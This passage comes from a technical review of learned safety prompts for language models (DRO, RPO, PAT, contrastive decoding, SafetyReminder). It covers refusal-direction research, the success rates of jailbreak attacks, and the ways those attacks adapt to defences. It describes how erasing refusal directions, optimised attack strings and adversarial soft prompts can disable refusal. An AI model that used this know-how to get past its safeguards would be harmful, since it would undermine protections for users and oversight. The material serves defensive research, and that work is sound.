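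The results were similar with the other two starting prompts. AdvBench compliance fell from 13.5% to 2.1% with Mistral's prompt and from 19.1% to 2.5% with the shortened one. General quality dropped slightly, by 1.2 and 3.0 points on AlpacaEval. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the shortened prompt did worse because it has fewer vectors and so less capacity.

The jailbreak test used strings from GCG, an automated attack, that were optimised against Llama 2 and then reused on all eight models. The attack was weak even without a safety prompt, raising average AdvBench compliance only from 49.4% to 54.1%, and Llama 2 itself complied with just 2% of the requests. DRO's 3.1% compliance rate therefore shows that its protection survives some unfamiliar text in the request, but it is little evidence of protection against an attacker who optimises against the trained prompt. Ordinary prompt tuning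 did not reliably protect models even against this weak attack. Under attack, Llama 2 complied with 27% of requests after prompt tuning, compared with 0% with the written prompt.

Removing one term of the loss at a time shows where DRO's gains come from. Without L_r, AdvBench compliance rose back to 10.0%, almost as high as with the written prompt. Without L_U, refusal stayed strong but the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 52.6%. Removing L_h made little difference with Llama 2's prompt but raised AdvBench compliance from 2.5% to 6.1% with the shortened prompt.

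Zheng and colleagues also varied the data used to find the refusal direction. When they replaced the harmful questions with AdvBench requests, which are phrased as commands, compliance on MaliciousInstruct stayed at 1.6% but the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 59.0%. They suspect that the difference in format interfered with capturing harmfulness. When they trained the shortened prompt, estimating the direction from one written prompt instead of three raised MaliciousInstruct compliance from 2.3% to 4.1%.

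The trained prompts stayed close to their starting text. When the researchers replaced each vector with the nearest real token, 18 of the 24 exactly matched the written prompts they had started from, and the other six differed only slightly. Yet the trained prompts behaved quite differently from the written ones, so an operator has to test a soft prompt even when it translates into readable text.

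### Whether refusal is one direction

The plots show that safety prompts shift hidden states and that refusals rise at the same time. This correlation cannot show that movement along one direction causes the refusals, because a prompt changes many things inside a model at once. The two plotted components also capture only 23% to 55% of the variation, depending on the model. Because the models refuse harmful questions more often, a direction fitted to refusals will partly reflect harmfulness. DRO's results are stronger evidence, since the gains largely disappeared without L_r, but a trained prompt also alters every layer. To isolate the effect of one direction, researchers have to change it inside the model while keeping the input the same.

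In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested how a single direction in a model's hidden states affects refusal, using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the direction by subtracting a model's average hidden states on harmless instructions from those on harmful instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction throughout the model sharply reduced refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal, although Arditi and colleagues leave open whether it represents refusal, harm, danger or something without a simple name.

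One of Arditi and colleagues' results suggests that safety prompts also work in another way. With the direction erased, Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% on HarmBench without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default safety prompt. For the 70B model, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Their further analysis suggests that the prompt's content does not fully explain the effect, and that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts in general than the Qwen models they compared it with. Either way, the movement that Zheng and colleagues plotted is probably only part of what a safety prompt does.

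Later work found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In every model they found cones of up to five dimensions, where a cone is the set of all positive combinations of a few perpendicular directions. Directions throughout the cone influence refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grows.

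Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one of two such directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that kept their strength when the others were erased, and still found several. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four of these together disabled refusal more effectively than erasing the direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds. Input text could also affect these directions, and attack strings optimised partly to suppress one of them succeeded 36% of the time.

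This matters for DRO because its loss strengthens refusal along one direction, so an attack that suppresses a different mechanism might still work. The penalty L_U may help a little, since it keeps the trained prompt's other effects close to those of the written prompt, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

Models also represent different types of refusal differently. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. The directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them to the model's hidden states had much the same effect on how often it refused. In Gemma 2 9B, refusal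 rose from 50% to at least 92% both on requests that called for it and on harmless ones. For these figures, the directions were added at a strength that made the model refuse nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues report that the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. The style of refusal changed with the direction. For example, the model might raise a moral objection or say that it has no body.

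A separate direction for each category of harm therefore does not by itself prevent over-refusal. If the same shift applies to every request, harmless requests move too. DRO avoids this by making the shift depend on the request, and a collection of category-specific prompts would also need to do this.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zheng and colleagues' explanation assumes that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes the fixed markers that the chat software adds after the request. For harmful requests that the model had accepted, the hidden states at the end of the request resembled those of harmful requests it had refused, but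 at the end of the whole input they resembled those of harmless requests it had accepted. The hidden states thus seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse at the end of the whole input. Zhao and colleagues reported in a conference presentation that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

They also ran a causal test in which they described a harmless request and asked the model whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request. The second is harder to interpret because "No" is also a typical refusal word. Zhao and colleagues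 say that the refusal direction may simply elicit such words, in which case it would keep the answer at "No" whatever the model's judgement was.

Some jailbreaks in these experiments lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A prompt that reconnected the two signals could in theory stop such attacks. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions by changing the model's weights instead of its prompt.

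DRO takes its measurements at the last input position in the last layer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found that this is where hidden states follow the refusal decision most closely. They studied requests that one of their 15 models refused and another answered. A score that reflects only the request cannot agree with both models, so it gets zero on their measure of agreement. A score based on Zhao and colleagues' method got 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the whole input, while a direct estimate of the model's own refusal probability got 0.45. At the final position, the link to the decision appeared about halfway through the layers and was strongest near the last layer.

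DRO's harmfulness term therefore probably acts on a state that mostly reflects the decision to refuse, which would help explain why removing the term often changed so little. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that the refusal term already requires the model to distinguish harmful requests. Adding a loss at the end of the request might preserve a more independent harm signal, but it is uncertain how useful that signal would be.

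Mishra and colleagues tested the signal on requests reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked alarming. Before the rewording, nearly every method was close to perfect. On the reworded requests, Zhao and colleagues' method, trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 65% of the time. A simple classifier that only counts words and word pairs, trained on the same examples, did so 75% of the time. More flexible methods of reading the hidden states reached 81%, about the same as classifiers that used a general-purpose text encoder. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* also warns that such methods can rely on wording, and found that different kinds of harm do not share a single direction.

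The same problem could affect the original plots. Zheng and colleagues matched each pair of questions by verb and length, but the other words differed, and phrases such as "against their will" may be enough to separate the groups. The plots show that the models' hidden states differ between openly harmful and plainly harmless questions, but not that the models have a general concept of harm that a prompt can rely on when the wording is misleading.

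Persuasive wording is a hard case for DRO, which can amplify a distinction between harmful and harmless requests, because such wording may leave little distinction to amplify. The models in Mishra and colleagues' study typically refused 65% of harmful requests after changes such as slang or misspellings, but only 5% when a legitimising argument surrounded the request. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that all their requests were clearly harmful or clearly harmless and that persuasive rewordings need further work. They also consider safety prompts far from sufficient without continued safety training of the model.

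## Benchmark tests of a single learned defensive prompt

DRO trains on plain requests, and its jailbreak test only reused strings optimised against one model. Two other methods, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), include jailbreaks in training. Each searches for one short hard prompt that makes a frozen model refuse harmful requests even inside a jailbreak. Both papers, published at NeurIPS 2024, report attack success rates close to zero on some models, but those figures depend heavily on the choice of attacks, judges and baselines.

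### How RPO trains a suffix

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, adapted adversarial training, a technique from image recognition in which a model learns from inputs altered to cause mistakes. RPO applies the idea to a prompt and leaves the model alone. Let x be a harmful request, A(x) the set of jailbroken versions of it, and s the defensive suffix. There are two losses:

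L_adv(x̃, s) = − log p(harmful answer | x̃, s)

L_safe(x̃, s) = − log p(refusal | x̃, s)

RPO looks for the suffix that solves

minimise over s: L_safe(x̃*, s), where x̃* is the member of A(x) with the lowest L_adv(x̃, s).

The suffix should make refusal as likely as possible on whichever version of the request currently makes the harmful answer most likely. Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, but each side minimises its own loss, whereas in a strict minimax problem the two sides push a single quantity in opposite directions. Training therefore rewards refusal directly and discourages harmful answers only indirectly. For example, if a new suffix raises the probability of the refusal text from 40% to 60%, L_safe falls from 0.92 to 0.51, even if the probability of the harmful answer hasn't changed.

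RPO trains on 25 requests from AdvBench. Every 50 steps, it applies three known jailbreak methods to the requests, with the current suffix in place, and keeps the one that works best. It then trains the suffix on the resulting prompts for the next 50 steps. The suffix is made of real tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly as a soft prompt can, so the optimiser uses the gradient to list 256 promising replacements at each position. It then tries 64 suffixes with randomly chosen replacements from those lists and keeps the one with the lowest L_safe.

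Zhou and colleagues optimized a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B for 500 steps, which took a few hours on one GPU. An operator places the suffix after the user's text, where its tokens can attend to the request.

### RPO on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The first tests used JailbreakBench and the three attacks used in training: PAIR, an automated attack that produces readable prompts; GCG, which produces strings that mostly look meaningless; and a popular jailbreak written by people. The table gives attack success rates with and without the suffix trained on Llama-2-7B.

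| Model | PAIR | GCG | Handwritten jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 58% → 0% | 79% → 70% |
| Qwen | 68% → 4% | 11% → 0% | 58% → 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 34% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The PAIR results are the most impressive, especially since the suffix came from a different model in five of the six cases. The other columns are less informative. Zhou and colleagues describe Llama-2-7B as the first model to be fully robust on JailbreakBench, but it had failed only 6 times in 300 without the suffix. GCG is also easy to stop, as each of the four other defences in the comparison cut its success rate on Vicuna to between 1% and 4%.

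With RPO's suffix, Vicuna still failed 70% of the time on the handwritten jailbreak, although RPO's training had included handwritten jailbreaks from the same website. Rephrasing the user's request worked far better, with a 15% failure rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna responds less to the suffix because it had little safety training. Xie and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their written reminder.

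These tests used Llama Guard as the judge. In Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges, Llama Guard missed most real jailbreaks, so the true attack success rates could be higher, both with and without the suffix.

HarmBench was a harder test, with a wider range of harmful behaviours and six attacks, four of which were not used in training. Average attack success fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna-13B, from 9.7% to 3.2% on Llama-2-7B, from 27.2% to 18.5% on GPT-3.5 and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. On those four attacks alone, GPT-4's average fell only from 14.8% to 13.5%.

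Unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain these smaller gains. The suffix was trained against PAIR, yet on GPT-4 it cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench. The two benchmarks use different requests and judges, and the published results don't show which difference matters more. Either way, the JailbreakBench figure is a poor guide to how well the suffix will work elsewhere.

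The suffix also lowered general quality somewhat. MT-Bench scores fell from 6.57 to 5.96 on Vicuna-13B and from 8.32 to 7.81 on GPT-3.5, with smaller drops on Llama-2-7B and GPT-4. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. RPO's training includes no harmless requests, so over-refusal is an obvious risk, but Zhou and colleagues report seeing no unnecessary refusals. They found that models sometimes mentioned the suffix in their answers, mainly when the request was short, and suggest adding it only to longer requests, which would be a crude way of choosing a prompt according to the request.

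### How PAT trains a prefix

Prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) puts a learned defensive prompt before the user's text and includes harmless questions in the training. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a 15-token prompt, 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, and 100 harmless questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing search queries.

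Training alternates between two updates. The first changes an attack string to make harmful answers more likely with the current prefix in place. The second changes the prefix to make refusals more likely despite the current attack string. The operator deploys only the prefix. RPO chooses among existing jailbreak methods every 50 steps, whereas PAT updates a single string in each of its 100 rounds.

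The prefix s minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

Loss(s) = α L_benign(s) + (1 − α) L_refusal(s)

L_benign is the negative log-probability of a good answer to a harmless question, and L_refusal is the negative log-probability of a refusal when a harmful request comes with the attack string. The total loss weights L_benign by α, which is between 0 and 1, and L_refusal by 1 − α. Suppose one candidate prefix has a benign loss of 1.0 and a refusal loss of 0.2, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. With α = 0.2, the totals are 0.36 and 0.58, so training favors the first prefix, which refuses more reliably. With α = 0.6, they are 0.68 and 0.54, so training favors the second, which answers harmless questions better. In Mo and colleagues' experiments on Vicuna-7B, a smaller α also gave more protection and lower MMLU scores. Longer prefixes gave more protection too, but making them too long could reduce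 general quality.

The search for better tokens works much as it does in RPO, but with 512 candidates per round instead of 64. The published algorithm uses the harmless questions only to help decide which candidate to keep, not to propose replacements.

Mo and colleagues collected the refusals for training by sending a model the plain harmful requests and recording its replies. The prefix is therefore trained to make the model respond to a jailbroken request as it would to the plain one. This works only if the model refuses the plain request, but even Vicuna usually does. *SafeDecoding* (2024), which proposes changing how a model picks the first tokens of its answer as a defence, measured an attack success rate of only 8% on Vicuna-7B for AdvBench requests without a jailbreak.

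### PAT's main comparison

Mo and colleagues tested PAT on AdvBench with five attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, ICA, PAIR and TAP. The table shows the average success rate of the five attacks and the MT-Bench scores.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B, attack success | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Llama-2-7B, attack success | Llama-2-7B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 6.55 | 32.6% | 6.75 |
| Handwritten self-reminder | 70.8% | 6.58 | 1.4% | 6.60 |
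| SmoothLLM | 24.8% | 4.55 | 2.2% | 5.81 |
| DRO | 10.0% | 6.45 | 1.0% | 6.23 |
| SafeDecoding | 4.2% | 6.63 | 0.8% | 6.07 |
| PAT | 1.8% | 6.68 | 0.8% | 6.78 |

SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several randomly altered copies of the request, did much worse on Vicuna and reduced quality far more. The 31 October 2024 version of the PAT paper doesn't include RPO in its comparison, so the table can't show which of the two optimised hard prompts works better.

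PAT's advantage is clearest on Vicuna, where AutoDAN succeeded 5% of the time and each of the other attacks 2% or less. Against DRO, AutoDAN succeeded 22% of the time and TAP 14%. On Llama-2-7B, almost every defense works. If each attack covered 100 requests, the self-reminder failed 7 times in 500 and PAT 4 times, which is too small a difference to prefer either on safety grounds.

The comparison with DRO also doesn't show whether hard prompts protect better than soft ones, because only PAT trained against an attack string, and the two methods use different losses and different harmless examples. Mo and colleagues also started DRO from a two-sentence safety prompt much shorter than Llama 2's full prompt. DRO did worse from a shortened prompt in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so the table may understate how well DRO can perform.

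### Problems with the baselines and the judge

The row for the self-reminder on Vicuna is almost certainly wrong. Its success rates for the five attacks are 92%, 72%, 56%, 79% and 55%, the same as with no defence. But its MT-Bench and MMLU scores differ from the undefended ones, so Mo and colleagues seem to have run those tests with the reminder in place. The attack success rates still match in the October 2024 version.

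Other studies make it hard to believe that the self-reminder has no effect. On the same model, *SafeDecoding* reports that a self-reminder cut GCG's success from 100% to 42%, AutoDAN's from 88% to 70% and PAIR's from 88% to 48%. Xie and colleagues also measured a smaller improvement on Vicuna. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* tested two written safety prompts on five other models of seven or eight billion parameters. Each prompt raised the safety rate against jailbreaks on every model, by 6 to 39 percentage points. With a correct row, the reminder would probably still perform much worse than PAT on Vicuna, but the gap would be smaller than the table implies.

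Mo and colleagues may have copied SafeDecoding's quality scores from the SafeDecoding paper instead of measuring them again. Both papers give 6.63 for Vicuna and 6.07 for Llama-2-7B with SafeDecoding, but their scores for the undefended models differ. Mo and colleagues report 6.55 for Vicuna and 6.75 for Llama-2-7B, while the SafeDecoding paper reports 6.70 and 6.38. If the scores were copied, Mo and colleagues' table compares results from different experiments. In that table, SafeDecoding appears to slightly improve Vicuna's answers, while the SafeDecoding paper reports a slight decline.

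These disagreements also matter for the claim that PAT improves general quality. Mo and colleagues attribute its higher MT-Bench score to better coding and reasoning answers, which outweighed worse answers in science and the humanities. But the gain is only 0.13 points on Vicuna and 0.03 on Llama-2-7B. For undefended Llama-2-7B, the three papers report scores of 6.18, 6.38 and 6.75, a spread several times larger than either gain. Mo and colleagues give no error bars, explaining that the errors are very small and that repeating the baseline attacks would take too much computation. The safest reading is that PAT does little harm to ordinary answers.

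Neither MT-Bench nor MMLU focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and neither do the Bing queries in the training data. PAT's good quality scores therefore provide little evidence about over-refusal.

The judging rules also favour the defence. For GCG, AutoDAN and ICA, an attack counts as successful only if the answer contains none of a list of phrases. The list includes standard refusals but also "Hello" and "It seems", so a harmful answer that opens with "Hello" would count as a refusal. PAT trains the model to produce refusal text, so it is particularly likely to do well under this rule. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a successful attack, so even an answer rated 9 would count as a successful defence.

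Success rates from different papers can't be compared directly because attack settings and judges vary. On undefended Llama-2-7B, PAIR succeeds 60% of the time in Mo and colleagues' tests, 18% in the SafeDecoding paper and 4% in Zhou and colleagues' JailbreakBench results. RPO's 0% and PAT's 1% against PAIR on this model therefore have very different baselines.

### Small training sets and transferred attacks

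Both methods train on only 25 harmful requests. Mo and colleagues take both their training and test requests from AdvBench, so the two sets have the same style and often similar topics. Zhou and colleagues train on AdvBench but test on other benchmarks, which is a better check on whether the prompt generalises. This check matters because the results on HarmBench are much weaker.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a bound on how well results from the training requests carry over to new ones. Its sampling term is

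√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of requests and 1 − δ the confidence level. With 25 requests and 95% confidence, the term is about 0.24, on a quantity that runs from 0 to 1. A bound that loose leaves room for almost any result on new requests. It doesn't mean that the suffix generalises badly, only that the case for it has to come from tests.

The more serious limitation concerns the attacks. In PAT's main comparison, the GCG and AutoDAN strings came from the undefended model, so these were transferred attacks. Mo and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the prefix, and they regard resistance to an attacker who knows everything as an ideal more than a practical goal. They did, however, run a separate test in which attackers had access to both the model and the defence:

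| Attack | Vicuna-7B, main test → adaptive test | Llama-2-7B, main test → adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1% → 23% | 0% → 12% |
| AutoDAN | 5% → 37% | 2% → 9% |
| PAIR | 1% → 21% | 1% → 15% |
| TAP | 2% → 18% | 1% → 13% |

The prefix still helps, since the same attacks succeed between 55% and 92% of the time on undefended Vicuna. But when attackers adapt to the prefix, the average success rate over the four attacks rises from about 2% to 25% on Vicuna and from 1% to 12% on Llama-2-7B. The "nearly 0%" in the paper's abstract describes attackers who haven't adapted. Zhou and colleagues report much smaller increases for RPO in their own adaptive test, but that result depends on how hard the attacker tried.

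### Moving a defensive prompt to another model

Because PAT's prefix is text, an operator can use it on a model without access to its weights. Mo and colleagues trained one prefix on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, then tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same five attacks.

| Defence | GPT-3.5, attack success | GPT-3.5, MT-Bench | GPT-4, attack success | GPT-4, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
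| None | 42.2% | 8.39 | 15.2% | 9.32 |
| Handwritten self-reminder | 6.4% | 5.57 | 4.2% | 6.28 |
| PAT | 2.6% | 8.06 | 0.8% | 8.77 |

The attack success rates in this table are averages over the five attacks. The handwritten reminder provides most of the safety benefit. PAT's larger advantage is in response quality, because the reminder lowered each model's MT-Bench score by about three points. The GCG and AutoDAN strings in this test came from Vicuna models, so they were transferred attacks too.

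The prefix also cut the average success rate of five types of human-written jailbreak from 18.8% to 1.4% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.8% to 0.8% on GPT-4. With the self-reminder, the rates were 4.8% and 2.2% respectively. For requests in Bengali, the prefix lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 13% to 0%. Mo and colleagues suspect that the prefix works across languages because it is gibberish instead of plain English, but they didn't test this. No model in either paper is newer than 2024, so these results may not apply to current systems.

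Mo and colleagues also transferred prefixes among four open models: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B. They report that transferred prefixes reduced attack success on all four. For example, a prefix trained on Llama-3-8B cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%. Protection was still strongest when the prefix was trained on the model it defended. Transfer worked especially well between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which Mo and colleagues attribute to similar architectures and training data. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so the same similarities may explain its good results with a Llama prefix. It is therefore better to train a prefix on the target model where possible, and otherwise to test a transferred one before relying on it.

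Soft prompts are harder to move between models. Their vectors have to match the size of the model's embeddings, so a prompt made of 4,096-number vectors doesn't fit a model that uses 5,120. When the sizes match, the same numbers can still have a different effect, because each model learns its own embeddings. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) describes soft prompts as not normally transferable. It trains a translator to turn them into text, but only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each further model would probably need its own.

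Translation into text can also lose much of what a soft prompt has learned. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested this on models that process images as well as text, by moving trained soft prompts to another version of the model and comparing them with written descriptions of the same prompts. The soft prompts did better on 18 of 20 object-detection datasets, by an average of 2.3 points on a standard accuracy measure. Even so, they lost most of their value when moved, and the remaining benefit varied between datasets. The paper also did not compare them with a hard prompt optimised to work on several models, as PAT's was. None of these papers shows that a soft safety prompt still protects a model after such a move.

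### Ease of training

Finding a good hard prompt takes much more trial and error than DRO's training, which takes 160 steps. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁶⁷ possible 15-token prefixes, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a token swap, so the optimiser has to test swaps directly. RPO tests 64 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 32,000 suffixes in total. PAT tests 512 candidates in each of 100 rounds, or 51,200 prefixes, and scores each one on both harmful and harmless examples. Updating the attack string takes further computation.

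The extra work may be worthwhile when one prompt can serve several models. PAT can train on more than one model at once by adding their gradients together, if the models divide text into the same tokens. This advantage matters little to an operator who runs a single open model and controls its embeddings, and who can avoid the search by using a soft prompt. PAT's prompts are gibberish, so they do not help an operator who wants a prompt that people can understand. Zhou and colleagues leave the search for meaningful suffixes to future work.

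## Benchmark tests of prompts used during decoding or generation

DRO, RPO and PAT each place one fixed prompt next to the request and then let the model answer as usual. Other methods keep using trained prompts while the model writes. One compares the model's predictions under two opposite prompts at every token, and another inserts a prompt into a half-written answer. Both did well on their developers' benchmarks, but they add computation throughout the answer.

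### Subtracting the predictions of a harmful prompt

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Contrastive decoding methods compute two sets of logits and subtract one from the other. One of these methods, Instructive Decoding, runs the same model twice, the second time with no system prompt or with an instruction that has the opposite aim.

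Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, replaced the handwritten instructions with two trained soft prompts. In their method, adversarial contrastive decoding (ACD), a safeguarding prompt makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests and an adversarial prompt makes it more likely to comply. The model processes the request once with each prompt, and ACD picks the next token using

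logit_ACD = logit_S − α · logit_A,

where S stands for the safeguarding prompt, A for the adversarial prompt, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose that only three tokens could begin the answer to a harmful request:

| Token | logit_S | logit_A | logit_ACD | Probability, safeguarding prompt alone | Probability, ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 35% | 70% |
| "Sure" | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 52% | 14% |
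| "The" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 16% |

With the safeguarding prompt alone, the model would most likely start with "Sure". The adversarial prompt raises the logit for "Sure" far more than the logits for other tokens, so subtracting the adversarial prompt's logits makes "Sorry" the most likely first token.

On a harmless request, the two prompts should produce similar logits. If the logits were identical, subtracting half of one set from the other would halve every logit and leave their order unchanged, so a model that always picks the top token would give the same answer. With α = 1, the logits would cancel out, leaving no basis for choosing a token. Zhang and colleagues found that safety first rose and then fell as α increased, and they recommend 0.4 or 0.5.

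The formula also implies that the defense would weaken if a jailbreak made the model as compliant under the safeguarding prompt as under the adversarial one. The two sets of logits would then be nearly the same, so the subtraction would change little.

### How ACD trains its two prompts

ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions. A version of Llama 2 without safety training then answered each instruction three times, once with a handwritten safe prompt, once with a handwritten opposite prompt and once with no prompt. ChatGPT labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and the resulting 600 instruction–answer pairs formed the anchor dataset. The researchers chose this version of Llama 2 because its answers to harmful instructions were a fairly even mix of both.

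Both soft prompts start from the embeddings of the handwritten ones. The safeguarding prompt minimises the sum of three losses, averaged over tokens:

- L_p = −log p for the tokens of refusals of harmful instructions
- L_n = −log(1 − p) for the tokens of compliant answers to harmful instructions
- L_r = −log p for the tokens of answers to harmless instructions

The second loss directly penalises harmful answers, which ordinary prompt tuning doesn't do. A token in such an answer adds 2.30 to the loss if its probability is 0.9, and 0.11 if its probability is 0.1. The adversarial prompt has the opposite objective on harmful instructions and the same objective on harmless ones.

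Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, a longer version of the paper, that training takes less than three minutes per model. They also note that the adversarial prompt acts as a jailbreak. An operator who uses ACD therefore has to keep the prompt from leaking, although an outsider could use it only with access to the model's embeddings.

### ACD's results and running cost

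Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks, with ChatGPT as the judge. The table gives average safety rates.

| Model | Handwritten safe prompt | Instructive Decoding (second run without a prompt) | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 50.4% | 86.2% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 72.0% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| Bloom 7B | 41.6% | 60.2% | 75.6% |
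| Guanaco 7B | 72.6% | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Guanaco 13B | 78.6% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.2% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 92.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Average | 71.4% | 85.4% | 92.4% |

Contrasting two runs, without any training, accounted for 14 points of ACD's 21-point gain over the handwritten prompt. The trained prompts added the other seven, mostly on models with little safety training. On Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both trained with RLHF, the handwritten prompt already scored at least 98% on all three benchmarks, so ACD could add almost nothing.

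The uncensored models refused many requests when given a handwritten prompt, so they were still able to refuse after instruction training that contained no safety examples. The good results on these models therefore need not conflict with the idea that a prompt can only bring out refusals the model has already learned.

The adversarial prompt's contribution varies by model. Removing it from the second run lowered uncensored Llama 2's safety rate on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, from 95% to 68%, but lowered uncensored Llama 3's only from 100% to 98%. The safeguarding prompt is essential for both models. Without any prompt in the first run, subtracting the adversarial prompt's logits gave safety rates of 23% or less. The published comparisons leave out DRO, so it is unclear from them whether two trained prompts work better than one good one.

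The evidence on general quality covers only three models. On AlpacaEval, the two uncensored Llama models scored about the same with ACD as without it, but Guanaco 7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%. Neither AlpacaEval nor TruthfulQA, the other test of general quality, focuses on harmless requests that look harmful, so ACD's effect on over-refusal remains uncertain.

The only jailbreak test used two fixed, published prompts on Mistral 7B Instruct. ACD raised the safety rate from 21% to 75% on one and from 44% to 96% on the other.

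ACD's main practical drawback is that the model has to process two inputs for every answer, which the longer version lists as a limitation. This roughly doubles the computation and memory each conversation needs. An operator can run the two inputs in parallel, so users might not wait twice as long, but the same hardware would serve fewer users.

### Warnings that come too late

ACD acts at every token, while *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) intervenes when an answer starts to look harmful. Tang and colleagues studied vision-language models, which convert an image into vectors and process them together with the text embeddings. When attacked, these models often started a harmful answer but ended it with a warning that the activity was illegal or dangerous. The researchers call this delayed safety awareness.

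*The Safety Reminder* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, first measured the delay. It tested two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on harmful requests from two benchmarks. It searched their answers for a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and "is illegal", and recorded the position of each match relative to the length of the answer. As the limit on answer length rose, the matches increasingly clustered near the end. The 2026 version adds an attack that sets how the answer begins, and again finds safety phrases mostly at the beginning and end.

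Phrase positions are weak evidence of when a model recognises harm. The list also includes "avoid" and "It is important to note", which could appear because the model tends to end with general advice. Tang and colleagues therefore also compared hidden states on 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar text but different images. The two groups were distinguishable when the model began its answer, less so partway through, and distinguishable again after the researchers inserted their trained prompt. The drop in separation partway through supports their account. Its return is less surprising, because the prompt's training rewards that separation.

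The early separation also suggests that the models can represent a request as harmful and still comply, as Zhao and colleagues found in text models.

### How SafetyReminder intervenes

The trained prompt has only four vectors. Its training set contains 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples, each with an image, a text request and the beginning of an answer. For harmful examples, that beginning comes from a harmful answer. The soft prompt goes after it, and training rewards a refusal from that point on. For harmless examples, training rewards continuing the answer as if nothing had been inserted. The full loss is

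L = L_harmful + L_benign + 0.05 L_cls.

The first two terms are the negative log-probabilities of the refusal and of the normal continuation. The third has the same form as DRO's refusal loss and is lower when a classifier correctly labels the hidden state as harmful or harmless. The classifier's input is the last layer's hidden state, reduced to a few principal components.

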